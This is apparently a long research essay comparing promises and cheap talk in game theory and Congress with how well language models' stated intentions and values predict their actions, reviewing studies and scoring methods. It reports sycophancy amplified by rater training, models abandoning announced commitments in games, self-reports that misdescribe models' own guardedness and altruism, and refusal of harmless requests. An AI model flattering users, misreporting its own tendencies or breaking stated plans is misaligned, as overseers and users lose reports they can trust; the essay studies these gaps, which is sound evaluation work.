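The official in Crawford and Sobel's game reports a fact that is already settled. A promise is different, because the speaker can still decide whether to make it true, and the listener's belief may affect that decision. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want the listener to believe it.

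Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together but are driving separately. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. Someone who ends up alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her statement is self-committing, because if Roberto believes her and goes there, she gets 3 by going there too and 0 or less by going anywhere else. It is also self-signalling, because if she were going to Eatery 3, sending Roberto to Eatery 2 would leave her eating alone. Roberto can therefore believe her even though she has promised nothing and would not be punished for lying.

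Talk is much less informative in the prisoner's dilemma. Susan and Roberto now share a project, and each chooses how hard to work. The first number in each cell is Susan's payoff.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan promises Roberto that she will work hard. If he believes her and works hard, she gets 8 by slacking and 7 by keeping her promise. If he slacks, she gets 6 by slacking and 5 by keeping it. The promise is not self-committing, because she does better by slacking even if he believes her. It is also not self-signalling, because she gains 2 from his hard work whatever she plans to do, so she wants him to believe her either way.

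The two tests can also give different answers. Suppose two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. The statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But a speaker who plans to hunt rabbits also has a reason to say it, because that speaker gets 8 rather than 7 if the partner hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal in practice.

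Punishment can make a promise credible by changing the payoffs. If Susan lost 2 points for breaking her promise, she would get 7 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it when Roberto works hard, and 5 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it when he doesn't. This is roughly how Bernhard and Sulkin explain why legislators seldom vote against bills they cosponsored. Susan's promise would then predict her behavior well, but it would no longer be cheap talk.

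Both tests depend on knowing what the speaker wants, and a table of payoffs may not capture all of that. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player did, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. The payoff table may also be incomplete when researchers have language models announce their moves in such games.

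### What voters can learn before the vote

Campaign promises look like Sally's claim to high ability when she wants the better job whatever her ability. Every candidate wants to win, so all of them would be expected to claim to agree with the voters. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2014) shows why some might admit that they disagree.

In Kartik and Van Weelden's theory, the winner of an election learns something about the state of the world and then chooses a policy. Some candidates want the same policies as the voter, while others lean to one side but still respond to circumstances. All of them like holding office and want a reputation for sharing the voter's views. An elected politician whose views are still uncertain to the voter will therefore favour whichever policy a politician who shares the voter's views would be more likely to choose, even when circumstances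 call for the other one. If the concern for reputation is strong enough, this pandering harms the voter more than a politician whose views are known to differ from the voter's would, since that politician has no such reputation to protect. Their example is Richard Nixon's trip to China. Nixon was a known anti-communist, so he didn't have to worry about looking soft on communism, as a more moderate president might have.

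Honest admissions can occur in an equilibrium where candidates who share the voter's views always say so, while the others sometimes claim to share them and sometimes admit that they don't. Those who admit it win more often, which makes up for being known to disagree. Suppose that 60 candidates in 100 share the voter's views and half of the other 40 admit that they don't. A candidate who claims to agree has a 75 percent chance of actually agreeing (60 out of 80), while one who admits disagreement certainly disagrees, so the unpopular statement is more informative. It also predicts behaviour in office, since a candidate who has made it has less reason to pander afterwards.

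The result holds only if candidates care more about reputation than about policy, and more about office than about reputation. Even then, if few candidates share voters' views, voters would be better off if campaigns told them nothing. The argument is mathematical, with Nixon and a few other politicians as illustrations. It fits Ringquist and colleagues' finding that members more often broke promises to protect the environment, if those promises are the more popular kind to make.

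Voters also know a candidate's party before the candidate says anything. Snyder and Ting (2001), in *An Informational Rationale for Political Parties*, argue that a party label is informative because membership is more burdensome for people whose views are far from the party's, so they tend to stay out or leave. They offer some evidence of this burden. Members of Congress whose voting records were more than one standard deviation from their party's average were over 25 percent more likely to retire in any given term. Survey respondents could tell liberal representatives from conservative ones, but mostly by party, and could barely distinguish more liberal from more conservative members of the same party.

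In *Roll Calls, Party Labels, and Elections* (2003), Snyder and Ting assume that a member's party label identifies an interval containing the member's true position, and that roll-call votes may narrow it. The interval resembles the official's vague message, except that the member must accept the burdens of party membership to send it. They expect members to disguise their views mainly in moderate districts, where an extreme incumbent could lose to a more centrist challenger. Retiring House members from such districts changed how they voted in the way this predicts, which is some evidence that fear of voters had been affecting their votes.

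Legislators can make a statement more believable by spending effort on it. *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron, 2021) studies bills that have no chance of becoming law. Drafting these bills takes time, so a member who cares about an issue can show it by introducing more of them than a less committed colleague would bother to. Among 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016, most appeared to have no chance. As the theory predicted, these hopeless bills came disproportionately from members whose districts cared about the topic and from members whose positions were far from existing policy. The theory also predicted that members would introduce more of them when a real chance to change the law was approaching, but they did not introduce significantly more.

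### Is a language model in the legislator's position?

As part of training a language model, developers have people compare pairs of answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns from their choices to score new answers, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. If the people comparing answers like being agreed with, training can reward agreeable statements much as Park found that voters reward grandstanding.

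There is good evidence that training on human ratings can make a model agree with users more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when this happens. In its idealised version of training, the original probability of an answer with reward *r* is multiplied by *e*^(β*r*), where β is the strength of training, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a user says something false, and agreeing answers score just enough higher than corrections to double their relative weight. A model that agreed half the time before training will now agree two times in three, but one that agreed one time in 100 will agree only about two times in 100, so a model that was already sure of the facts changes little. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration tested. *Do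 Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Agreeing with a false claim differs from announcing a plan and then ignoring it, so linking the two requires an argument. A rater can reward "I will stop offering discounts" as soon as it appears, without seeing whether the discounts stop. Developers can train actions separately, for example by testing whether the model's code works. If neither kind of training compares the model's announcements with its later actions, neither trains the model to make them match. Claudius's announcement about discount codes is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with Claudius having lost its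 notes. A developer who scored announcements against later actions could presumably train a model to do what it announces.

A legislator expects to benefit from a popular statement at the next election. Even if training rewards a language model for agreeable talk, that training has normally ended by the time the model is deployed, so the model may gain nothing from pleasing the next customer. Its agreeableness would then be more like a habit than a strategy, and Farrell and Rabin's tests would be hard to apply because they depend on what the speaker would want once believed.

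In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the official's position in Crawford and Sobel's game, with payoffs stated in the prompt and biases from 0 to 0.12. They collected 39,569 responses and scored how much each message revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the true number to the nearest twentieth). At the largest bias, the theory allows a score of at most 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that too often ignored the required format. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

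Inability explains only part of the models' failure to be strategically vague. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and condition. The other four almost never did. The researchers added a direct check of the stated numbers because the original analysis had misread messages that named an interval. This is evidence that a payoff written into a prompt doesn't influence a model the way re-election influences a legislator. It is weaker evidence about any preferences that a model has acquired in training, and the game involved reporting a fact rather than making a promise.

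The other objections to the comparison rest on how language models work. One is that a model may have no career to protect and, in a separate session, usually no memory of a promise it broke. Its developer may well care about a reputation for reliability and can retrain or replace the model, but that penalty comes from outside the model. The effort a pledge seems to show is also a poor guide to whether the model will keep it, since a model can write a detailed ten-page pledge about as easily as a vague one.

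Another objection is that an agent may carry out a plan simply because the announcement is still in its context, even if nobody else reads it. In Farrell and Rabin's theory, by contrast, Susan goes to Eatery 2 because Roberto believes her. An agent's announcements could therefore be more reliable than its incentives suggest. People may also feel bound by what they have said, so the difference is partly one of degree.

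Finally, testers can rerun a model. Each legislator votes once on a given bill, so researchers cannot see how the same member would have voted without the promise. Hasani Balyani and colleagues could give every model the same 200 facts under each bias and each wording of the instructions. A tester can run an agent through the same step a few hundred times with the announcement and a few hundred times without it. The results apply only to that version of the model in that situation, so a different version or a longer task would need its own runs.

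## How can the match between words and actions be measured fairly?

The simplest score is how often a statement and an act agree, as in the finding that members of Congress voted in line with their questionnaire answers 73 percent of the time. When the act is rare, this score can be very high even if the statements don't help predict the act.

Suppose testers put a model in 100 situations, asking before each one whether it would do something harmful, and it does the harmful thing in 10 of them. If it always answers "I would not", its answers match its behaviour 90 percent of the time, but they don't help anyone identify the 10 dangerous situations. A second model also does harm in 10 situations. It answers "I would" in 10 cases and is right about 4 of them, so its answers identify some of the dangerous situations even though they match its behaviour only 88 percent of the time.

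| | Does harm | Does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I would" | 4 | 6 |
| Said "I would not" | 6 | 84 |

This model agrees with its behaviour only 88 percent of the time, yet its answers are worth having. It does harm in 40 percent of the situations where it said it would, and in under 7 percent of the others. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, reflects the difference:

(4 × 84 − 6 × 6) / √(10 × 90 × 10 × 90) = 300 / 900 ≈ 0.33

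The same formula divides by zero for the model that always answers "I would not", because its answers never vary. *Strangers to Themselves* gives constant answers like these a score of zero.

Weather forecasters debated the same question in the 1880s. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95 percent of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct, and that criticism followed within six months. Tornadoes are rare, so nearly all the correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado. A fairer measure divides a forecaster's improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives Finley a score of 36 percent. The second model above scores 33 percent, since it reached agreement in 88 cases and chance alone would produce 82. The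 first model scores zero.

The accuracy of a model of legislators' votes should also be compared with that of a simple guess. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* describes software for estimating legislators' ideal points. For the US Senate of 1967–68, a single dimension classifies 80 percent of individual votes correctly. That is only 35 percent fewer errors than assuming that every senator voted with the majority on every roll call, a guess that must already have been right about 70 percent of the time.

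### Pairing statements with acts

A fair test pairs each statement with an equally specific act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* borrows psychology's rule that the question and the act should share a target, action, context and time. If a test has the model turn over cards for points, a matching question would be whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. "I see myself as someone who is cautious" doesn't match because it doesn't specify a game or an action.

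In people, broad personality traits seldom correlate with a particular behaviour above about 0.20, while intentions to perform that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. If a personality questionnaire fails to predict one of a model's choices, the reason may therefore be that the questionnaire is too broad, since it would do little better for a person. Testers can ask about a specific act instead, but only if they already know which act they are worried about.

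Testers must also decide whether the model chooses its statement or is given one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned the statements. In one of its six games, each member of a group takes between 0 and 5 fish from a lake, which collapses if the total catch is too large. The researchers told the model what it and everyone else had supposedly announced, then let it choose its catch in private. They tested every possible combination of announcements, so all nine models had the same incentives to break their word. If the models had written their own announcements, a cautious model might have promised little and so had few chances to break a promise.

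Assigning a model an announcement can show whether the statement affects what the model does next, but not whether the model's own statements predict its actions. For example, a model that ignores announcements and always takes five fish would probably have announced five if given the choice. If testers assign each of the six possible announcements equally often, this model will "break its promise" five times in six. In a game with two options, a model that ignores announcements would do so half the time. Shi and colleagues argue that models which abandon assigned commitments would probably abandon their own too. That is plausible, but the rate could also fall, because a model choosing its own announcement can announce what it is about to do.

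The next decision is whether to keep the statement and the act in one session, where the statement can influence the act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* ran each test both ways with the same settings, once with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation and once in separate conversations. It then checked whether the answers stayed the same across the two versions, and separately whether the behaviour did. If the answers stay the same but the behaviour changes when the questionnaire is out of view, the questionnaire was probably influencing the behaviour. The right choice depends on who will rely on the result. A single session matches the situation of a user who approves a plan and lets the agent continue, while a tester who questions a model before its release needs separate sessions.

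### Counting only real opportunities

As with a cosponsored bill that never reaches a vote, a promise that the model had no occasion to break says little about its reliability. Shi and colleagues therefore classify every possible deviation by whom it would benefit. A "win-win" deviation raises the model's payoff without harming the group, and a "selfish" one raises it at the group's expense. An "altruistic" deviation helps the group without benefiting the model, and a "sabotaging" one helps neither. For each category, they divide the number of deviations the model made by the number of situations in which it could have made one:

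rate = (deviations of this type) / (situations that allow this type)

Comparisons between games would be meaningless without the denominator. In their public goods game, players keep tokens or put them into a pot that is multiplied and shared, and every profitable deviation harms the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody accepts a small one. No deviation in that game counts as selfish by their definition, so a model that never deviates selfishly there has not shown restraint.

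The categories assume that everyone else will do as they announced. Suppose only one model announces that it will volunteer, and it then holds back in the hope that someone else will step in. The scheme labels this sabotage because the whole group would lose if the others kept to their announcements, but the model may have been trying to free-ride. The label describes what would happen to the payoffs and is weak evidence of the model's aim.

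### Ranking, average error and direction

When testers run each situation many times, they can ask the model to predict a rate instead of answering yes or no. *Strangers to Themselves* scores these predictions in three ways: their correlation with the measured rates, the average size of the error, and the average error with its sign kept. Suppose a model gives in to a user's mistaken objections 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time in four subjects. Here is how three sets of predictions would score.

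| Predicted rates (%) | Correlation | Average error (points) | Average signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | scored as 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The first two sets have the same average error but suit different purposes. A tester can use the first to see exactly where to look for problems, though it makes the model seem better behaved than it is. The second gives the correct overall rate but doesn't show where the problems are. The third also gives the correct overall rate, but a tester who relied on it would check the wrong subjects first.

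It helps to know when a model's errors consistently run in one direction, because testers can then correct for them. If a model regularly understates how often it does harm, testers can adjust its answers upward, much as voters can use the findings of Ringquist and colleagues to discount promises to protect the environment.

Two correlations may also not be comparable because one is calculated across runs and the other across situations, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a typical correlation covers about 54 runs of one model on one task, which differ in settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the randomness of the word choice. It shows whether the model acts more cautiously in the runs where it reports more caution. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the correlation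 is across situations, such as 23 exam subjects, and shows whether the model can tell where it is more likely to misbehave.

### What would an outsider have predicted?

Even a high correlation between a model's stated intentions and its later behaviour may come from knowledge that any observer has. Most people could guess that a model will give in more easily on obscure questions than on simple arithmetic, so the same prediction from the model gives no information particular to that model. A fair test therefore compares the model's stated intentions with a baseline prediction made without consulting it. *Strangers to Themselves* mainly uses the average measured behaviour of the other models in the same situation, excluding versions of the same model with a different reasoning setting.

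The researchers then calculate how far a model's statements correlate with its behaviour once the baseline is taken into account. If *s* is the statement, *a* the act and *b* the baseline, this partial correlation is

(*r*ₛₐ − *r*ₛᵦ × *r*ₐᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)]

Suppose a model's statements correlate with its acts at 0.40, and a baseline built from other models' behavior correlates with both at 0.60. The partial correlation between statements and acts, controlling for the baseline, is (0.40 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.06. The model's statements would therefore add very little to what the baseline already predicts.

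The result depends on which other models are in the average. An average of closely related models will predict the model's behavior better than an average of a mixed group, so the model's own statements will add less to the prediction. The baseline also requires measurements of other models in the same situation, which may not exist for a new and dangerous task.

As a second control, which needs no measurements of other models, the testers ask the same question with the same information, but about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the answer to the general question predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the model's answer about itself showed no special self-knowledge. That answer might still be a useful forecast. A buyer who only wants to know whether an agent will overspend may not care where the forecast came from, but someone choosing between two agents does, because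 both could give the same generic answer and behave differently. The researchers also check whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models.

### How high could the correlation go?

Measured behaviour contains error, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Suppose a model gives in about 30 percent of the time on average, and its true rates in different subjects typically lie about 10 percentage points from that average. With 20 questions per subject, chance alone also moves each measured rate by about 10 points. About half of the variation in measured rates between subjects is then noise, so someone who knew the true rates exactly would get a correlation of only about 0.70. With 80 questions per subject, the ceiling rises to about 0.89.

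*Strangers to Themselves* estimates the ceiling by using the measured rates and sample sizes to simulate the experiment 300 times in pairs. The reliability of the measurement is the correlation between the two simulations in a pair, averaged over all pairs. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, because a perfect predictor has no noise of its own while each simulated experiment does. The paper drops any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling below about 0.71. A correlation of 0.35 is half the maximum possible under a ceiling of 0.70, but only about 37% of it under a ceiling of 0.95.

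The ceiling also helps show how much a model could have known about itself. If the outside baseline correlates with the model's behaviour at *r* and the ceiling is *c*, then 1 − (*r*/*c*)² estimates the share of the reliable variation that other models' behaviour doesn't explain. This share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there proves very little. It was as high as 0.97 on tests of whether an agent breaks company policy.

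Some combinations are excluded because the behaviour never occurred. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of 24 scenarios involving blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, at 20 attempts each, so there was no ranking of scenarios to predict. Poole and colleagues exclude near-unanimous roll calls for a similar reason, which removed 77 of the Senate's 596 votes. Such exclusions make sense for a correlation, but they remove the best-behaved models, whose "I would not" was accurate every time. The average error can still include these models.

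### Who doesn't answer

Candidates decide whether to fill in a questionnaire, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *2016 Congressional Political Courage Test Results* (2016) reports response rates for Vote Smart's questionnaire, the successor to the one Ringquist and Dasse used. In 1996, the year they studied, 72 percent of congressional candidates answered. By 2016 the rate had fallen to 24 percent, with answers from 32 of 416 sitting members and 261 of 784 challengers. Vote Smart attributes the decline to fear that opponents will use the answers in attacks. If so, the candidates with the most awkward positions may be the least likely to answer, and a study of the rest would make campaign statements look more reliable than they are.

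Ringquist and Dasse dealt with this by using a bivariate probit model with selection, which estimates two yes-or-no outcomes together. The first is whether the candidate answers, and the second is how the candidate votes. Each equation adds up measured characteristics, such as party, and a random term for everything unmeasured:

answers if (measured factors) + *u* > 0

votes yes if (measured factors) + *e* > 0

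The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between *u* and *e*. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for answering are uncorrelated with the unmeasured reasons for voting yes, and a researcher can safely study only those who answered. If ρ is positive, candidates who answered are more inclined to vote yes than candidates with the same measured characteristics who didn't.

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) shows how large the effect can be. In a 1992 survey, 35 percent of Americans gave no opinion on whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children attend the same schools. Berinsky suspected that some were hiding opposition they thought would sound racist. He estimated ρ at 0.75, and correcting for it lowered estimated support from 49.4 to 35.9 percent.

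Nobody can check that figure directly, so Berinsky tested the method on the 1989 election for mayor of New York, in which David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. A poll that ended the day before the vote gave Dinkins 56.4 percent of the support for the two men, but he received 51.2 percent. A model without the correction predicted 55.3 percent, and the corrected model predicted 51.8. The corrected model's accuracy in one election could be luck. The method also works best with a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think, such as how many calls it took to reach them. Without one, the result depends heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed.

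Language models refuse questions too. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its behaviour under pressure when its reasoning was switched off, but answered the same question with reasoning on. A study that drops refusals without reporting them would therefore leave the model out of the results only when reasoning is off.

When a model refuses to say what it would do in a situation, testers can still observe what it does there. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about what it would do, then does harm in 2 of those 60 situations and in 12 of the 40 where it refused to answer. Its answers could all be accurate even though most of the harm occurred in situations where it had refused to answer. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this without any statistical correction.

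### When a model may say "it depends"

Many tests make the model choose between two options and don't let it refuse. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much that rule affects how closely a model's choices appear to match its words. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that earlier researchers had drawn from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI.

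To find out what a model says it values, the researchers asked it which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair of values, in both orders and in five wordings, and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one. Then they gave the model 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to turn the wins and losses into a second ranking, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

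They did this under three sets of rules.

| Asked about values | Given a dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "it depends" | Must choose | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "it depends" | May say "equal" or "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

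Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences. A model that must choose between privacy and creativity will name one even if it has no settled preference, which adds noise to the ranking. When it can decline, only firmer preferences remain. Models declined in 48 to 100 percent of the comparisons. The correlation of 0.7 therefore describes how well a model's choices match the priorities it stated when it could decline, and can't be assumed to hold for the comparisons where it declined.

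The fall in the third row is weak evidence that models act against their values. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" to about 70 percent. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model is neutral in 95 percent of cases, only 150 dilemmas remain for ranking 16 values, and the ranking may be mostly noise. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time, but a model with only a few dozen decisions could still be included.

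The rules in the second row seem the most sensible for predicting what an agent will do. An agent monitoring a clinical trial must either report a problem or not, and waiting is also a choice with consequences. Nothing similar forces it to rank privacy against creativity in the abstract. Even so, these correlations are weak evidence about tool calls, because the models only picked an option in a written dilemma without carrying it out.

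More capable models showed a closer match between words and actions under the second set of rules, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models that had a capability score. A different measure of correlation gave 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few models, so this result needs repeating. No such relation appeared under the other two sets of rules.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to improve the match by putting each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into the system prompt and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value in a conflict. A few small models, including Gemma 3 4B, then matched their stated ranking slightly better. Many others matched it less well, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such prompts improved the match by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six.

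If the mismatch arose simply because the models couldn't see the ranking, showing it to them should have helped. But the instruction may also have misrepresented what the models had said. The ranking came only from the comparisons they were willing to decide, so a model that had mostly answered "it depends" was given a strict order of 16 values that it had never endorsed. The scoring also credits every value behind the chosen action. Even a model that obeyed the prompt perfectly would therefore have raised the rating of any low-ranked value that often appeared beside a high-ranked one, and its two rankings would still have differed.

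## Do questionnaires and professed values predict behaviour?

Language models give fairly consistent answers to personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those answers predict behaviour, using two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). The other measures self-regulation, or how well someone controls their behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

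The researchers first compared six models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less when the questions were repeated. Their scores on different traits were also related much as people's are. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation.

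Han and colleagues then gave behavioural tests to 12 assistant models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one test, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where some cards won points and others lost them. Another test recorded whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. The other tests measured stereotyped associations and whether a model's confidence was accurate and steady. The researchers used research on people to predict the direction of most links between a trait and a task, for example that higher extraversion would go with more risk-taking.

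Only about 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, where chance would give 50 percent. Larger models did somewhat better. The links ran in the expected direction 68 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it sounds. A trait would count as a failure here if it reliably predicted a model's behaviour but in the opposite direction from the one seen in people, although a tester could still use it to predict what the model will do. The researchers also looked for correlations across repeated runs of each model, and these are hard to detect when a model describes itself almost identically every time.

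Their last experiment avoids both problems. When they told models to play an agreeable character, the models reported being much more agreeable, but the effect on whether they gave in to users was weak and inconsistent. Models told to play a self-controlled character likewise reported more self-regulation, but the instruction didn't reliably change how many risks they took in the card game.

### A questionnaire written for language models

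Human personality traits may be the wrong way to describe how language models differ. Contreras (2026, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*) therefore wrote 300 questions about observable model behaviour, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras used the pattern of answers to group 100 of the questions into five highly consistent scales.

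To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated all the replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about the differences between models.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
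|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

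The guardedness result is the most informative. People and AI judges agreed most about which models were cautious, so the models really did differ, but their own answers didn't reflect the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded.

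Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71 percent of the noise ceiling. With only 25 models, even this could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), so it may reflect a habit of adding unrequested material more than length.

Models' self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A developer who checked the self-reports only against AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The length and formatting of the replies didn't explain the difference between the two correlations. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but this was a single test with no correction for the study's other comparisons. The result is a reason to check AI judges against people, but it doesn't prove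 that the judges share a bias with the models they rate.

The form of the question mattered too. Some of the 300 questions described a scenario and offered four responses. How models ranked on direct statements about a tendency did not even predict how they ranked on scenario questions about the same tendency (the average correlation was −0.07).

### Matching each question to a situation

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tied their questions to particular situations. They started from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote the items as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model advises people who are upset to do this. They then generated scenarios from each of 155 statements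 and kept the 2,262 scenarios that three human reviewers all accepted as fair tests.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Grok 4 recommended booking immediately, while all ten human annotators preferred to wait. Each of 25 models advised the user 20 times in every scenario and separately rated its agreement with the original statements from 1 to 7.

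The researchers compared the models' self-ratings with their advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of annotators agreed on what to do. When one answer is obviously right, a model may give it regardless of its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

Those two midpoints don't mean the same thing, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that both options were plausible. A generally cautious adviser could reasonably favour the quicker option in many of them. A stronger reason to distrust the ratings is that they often didn't show which models were more impulsive or empathetic. Even within a single model, the advice sometimes followed a statement less often when the model agreed with it more strongly.

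The researchers had to tell the models to recommend exactly one option in no more than two sentences, because otherwise most of them presented both options as reasonable. The results therefore describe how models respond when users insist on a clear answer. They also cover only advice, and a model that tells a user to book a trip might be more careful if it were making the booking itself with the user's money.

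### Professed values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, studied 56 values, such as loyalty, creativity and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, which gave 14,784 actions. In separate questions, seven models then indicated whether they agreed with the value in that setting and chose between the two actions.

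The models' statements and choices disagreed in only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 cases. Shen and colleagues nevertheless report a large gap, because they use a measure called the F1 score, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 (1 would be perfect). It leaves out the cases in which a model both endorsed a value and acted on it:

F1 = 2 × (value rejected in both answers) / [2 × (value rejected in both answers) + mismatches]

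The models endorsed most values, so most of the matches were easy to get, like Finley's correct forecasts of no tornado. The F1 score measures how well the statements identify the less common cases in which a model rejects a value.

By a rough estimate, always guessing that GPT-4o-mini would act on a value would have predicted its choices about as well as believing its statements. The model had an F1 score of 0.56 and 1,144 mismatches, which implies that it rejected the value in both answers about 740 times. In another 415 cases, it endorsed the value but chose the action that rejected it. It therefore chose against the value about 16 percent of the time, which is how often the guess would have been wrong. Believing its statements would have been wrong in 15.5 percent of cases. For GPT-3.5-turbo, believing the statements was much worse than guessing. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it said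 that it rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it.

Some mismatches may come from how the researchers labelled the actions. In a setting about work in India, a model said it disagreed with social power, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a mismatch because the action involves control over others, but most managers do the same things. When 27 annotators checked a sample of 90 actions, the average correctness score was 0.88 out of 1, so poor labels could explain a fair part of a mismatch of 14 to 19 percent.

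*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' self-assessments with their choices on one value, altruism. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5 percent altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time in a two-option task. Three-quarters of the models overestimated their altruism, and only three combined highly altruistic choices with an accurate self-assessment.

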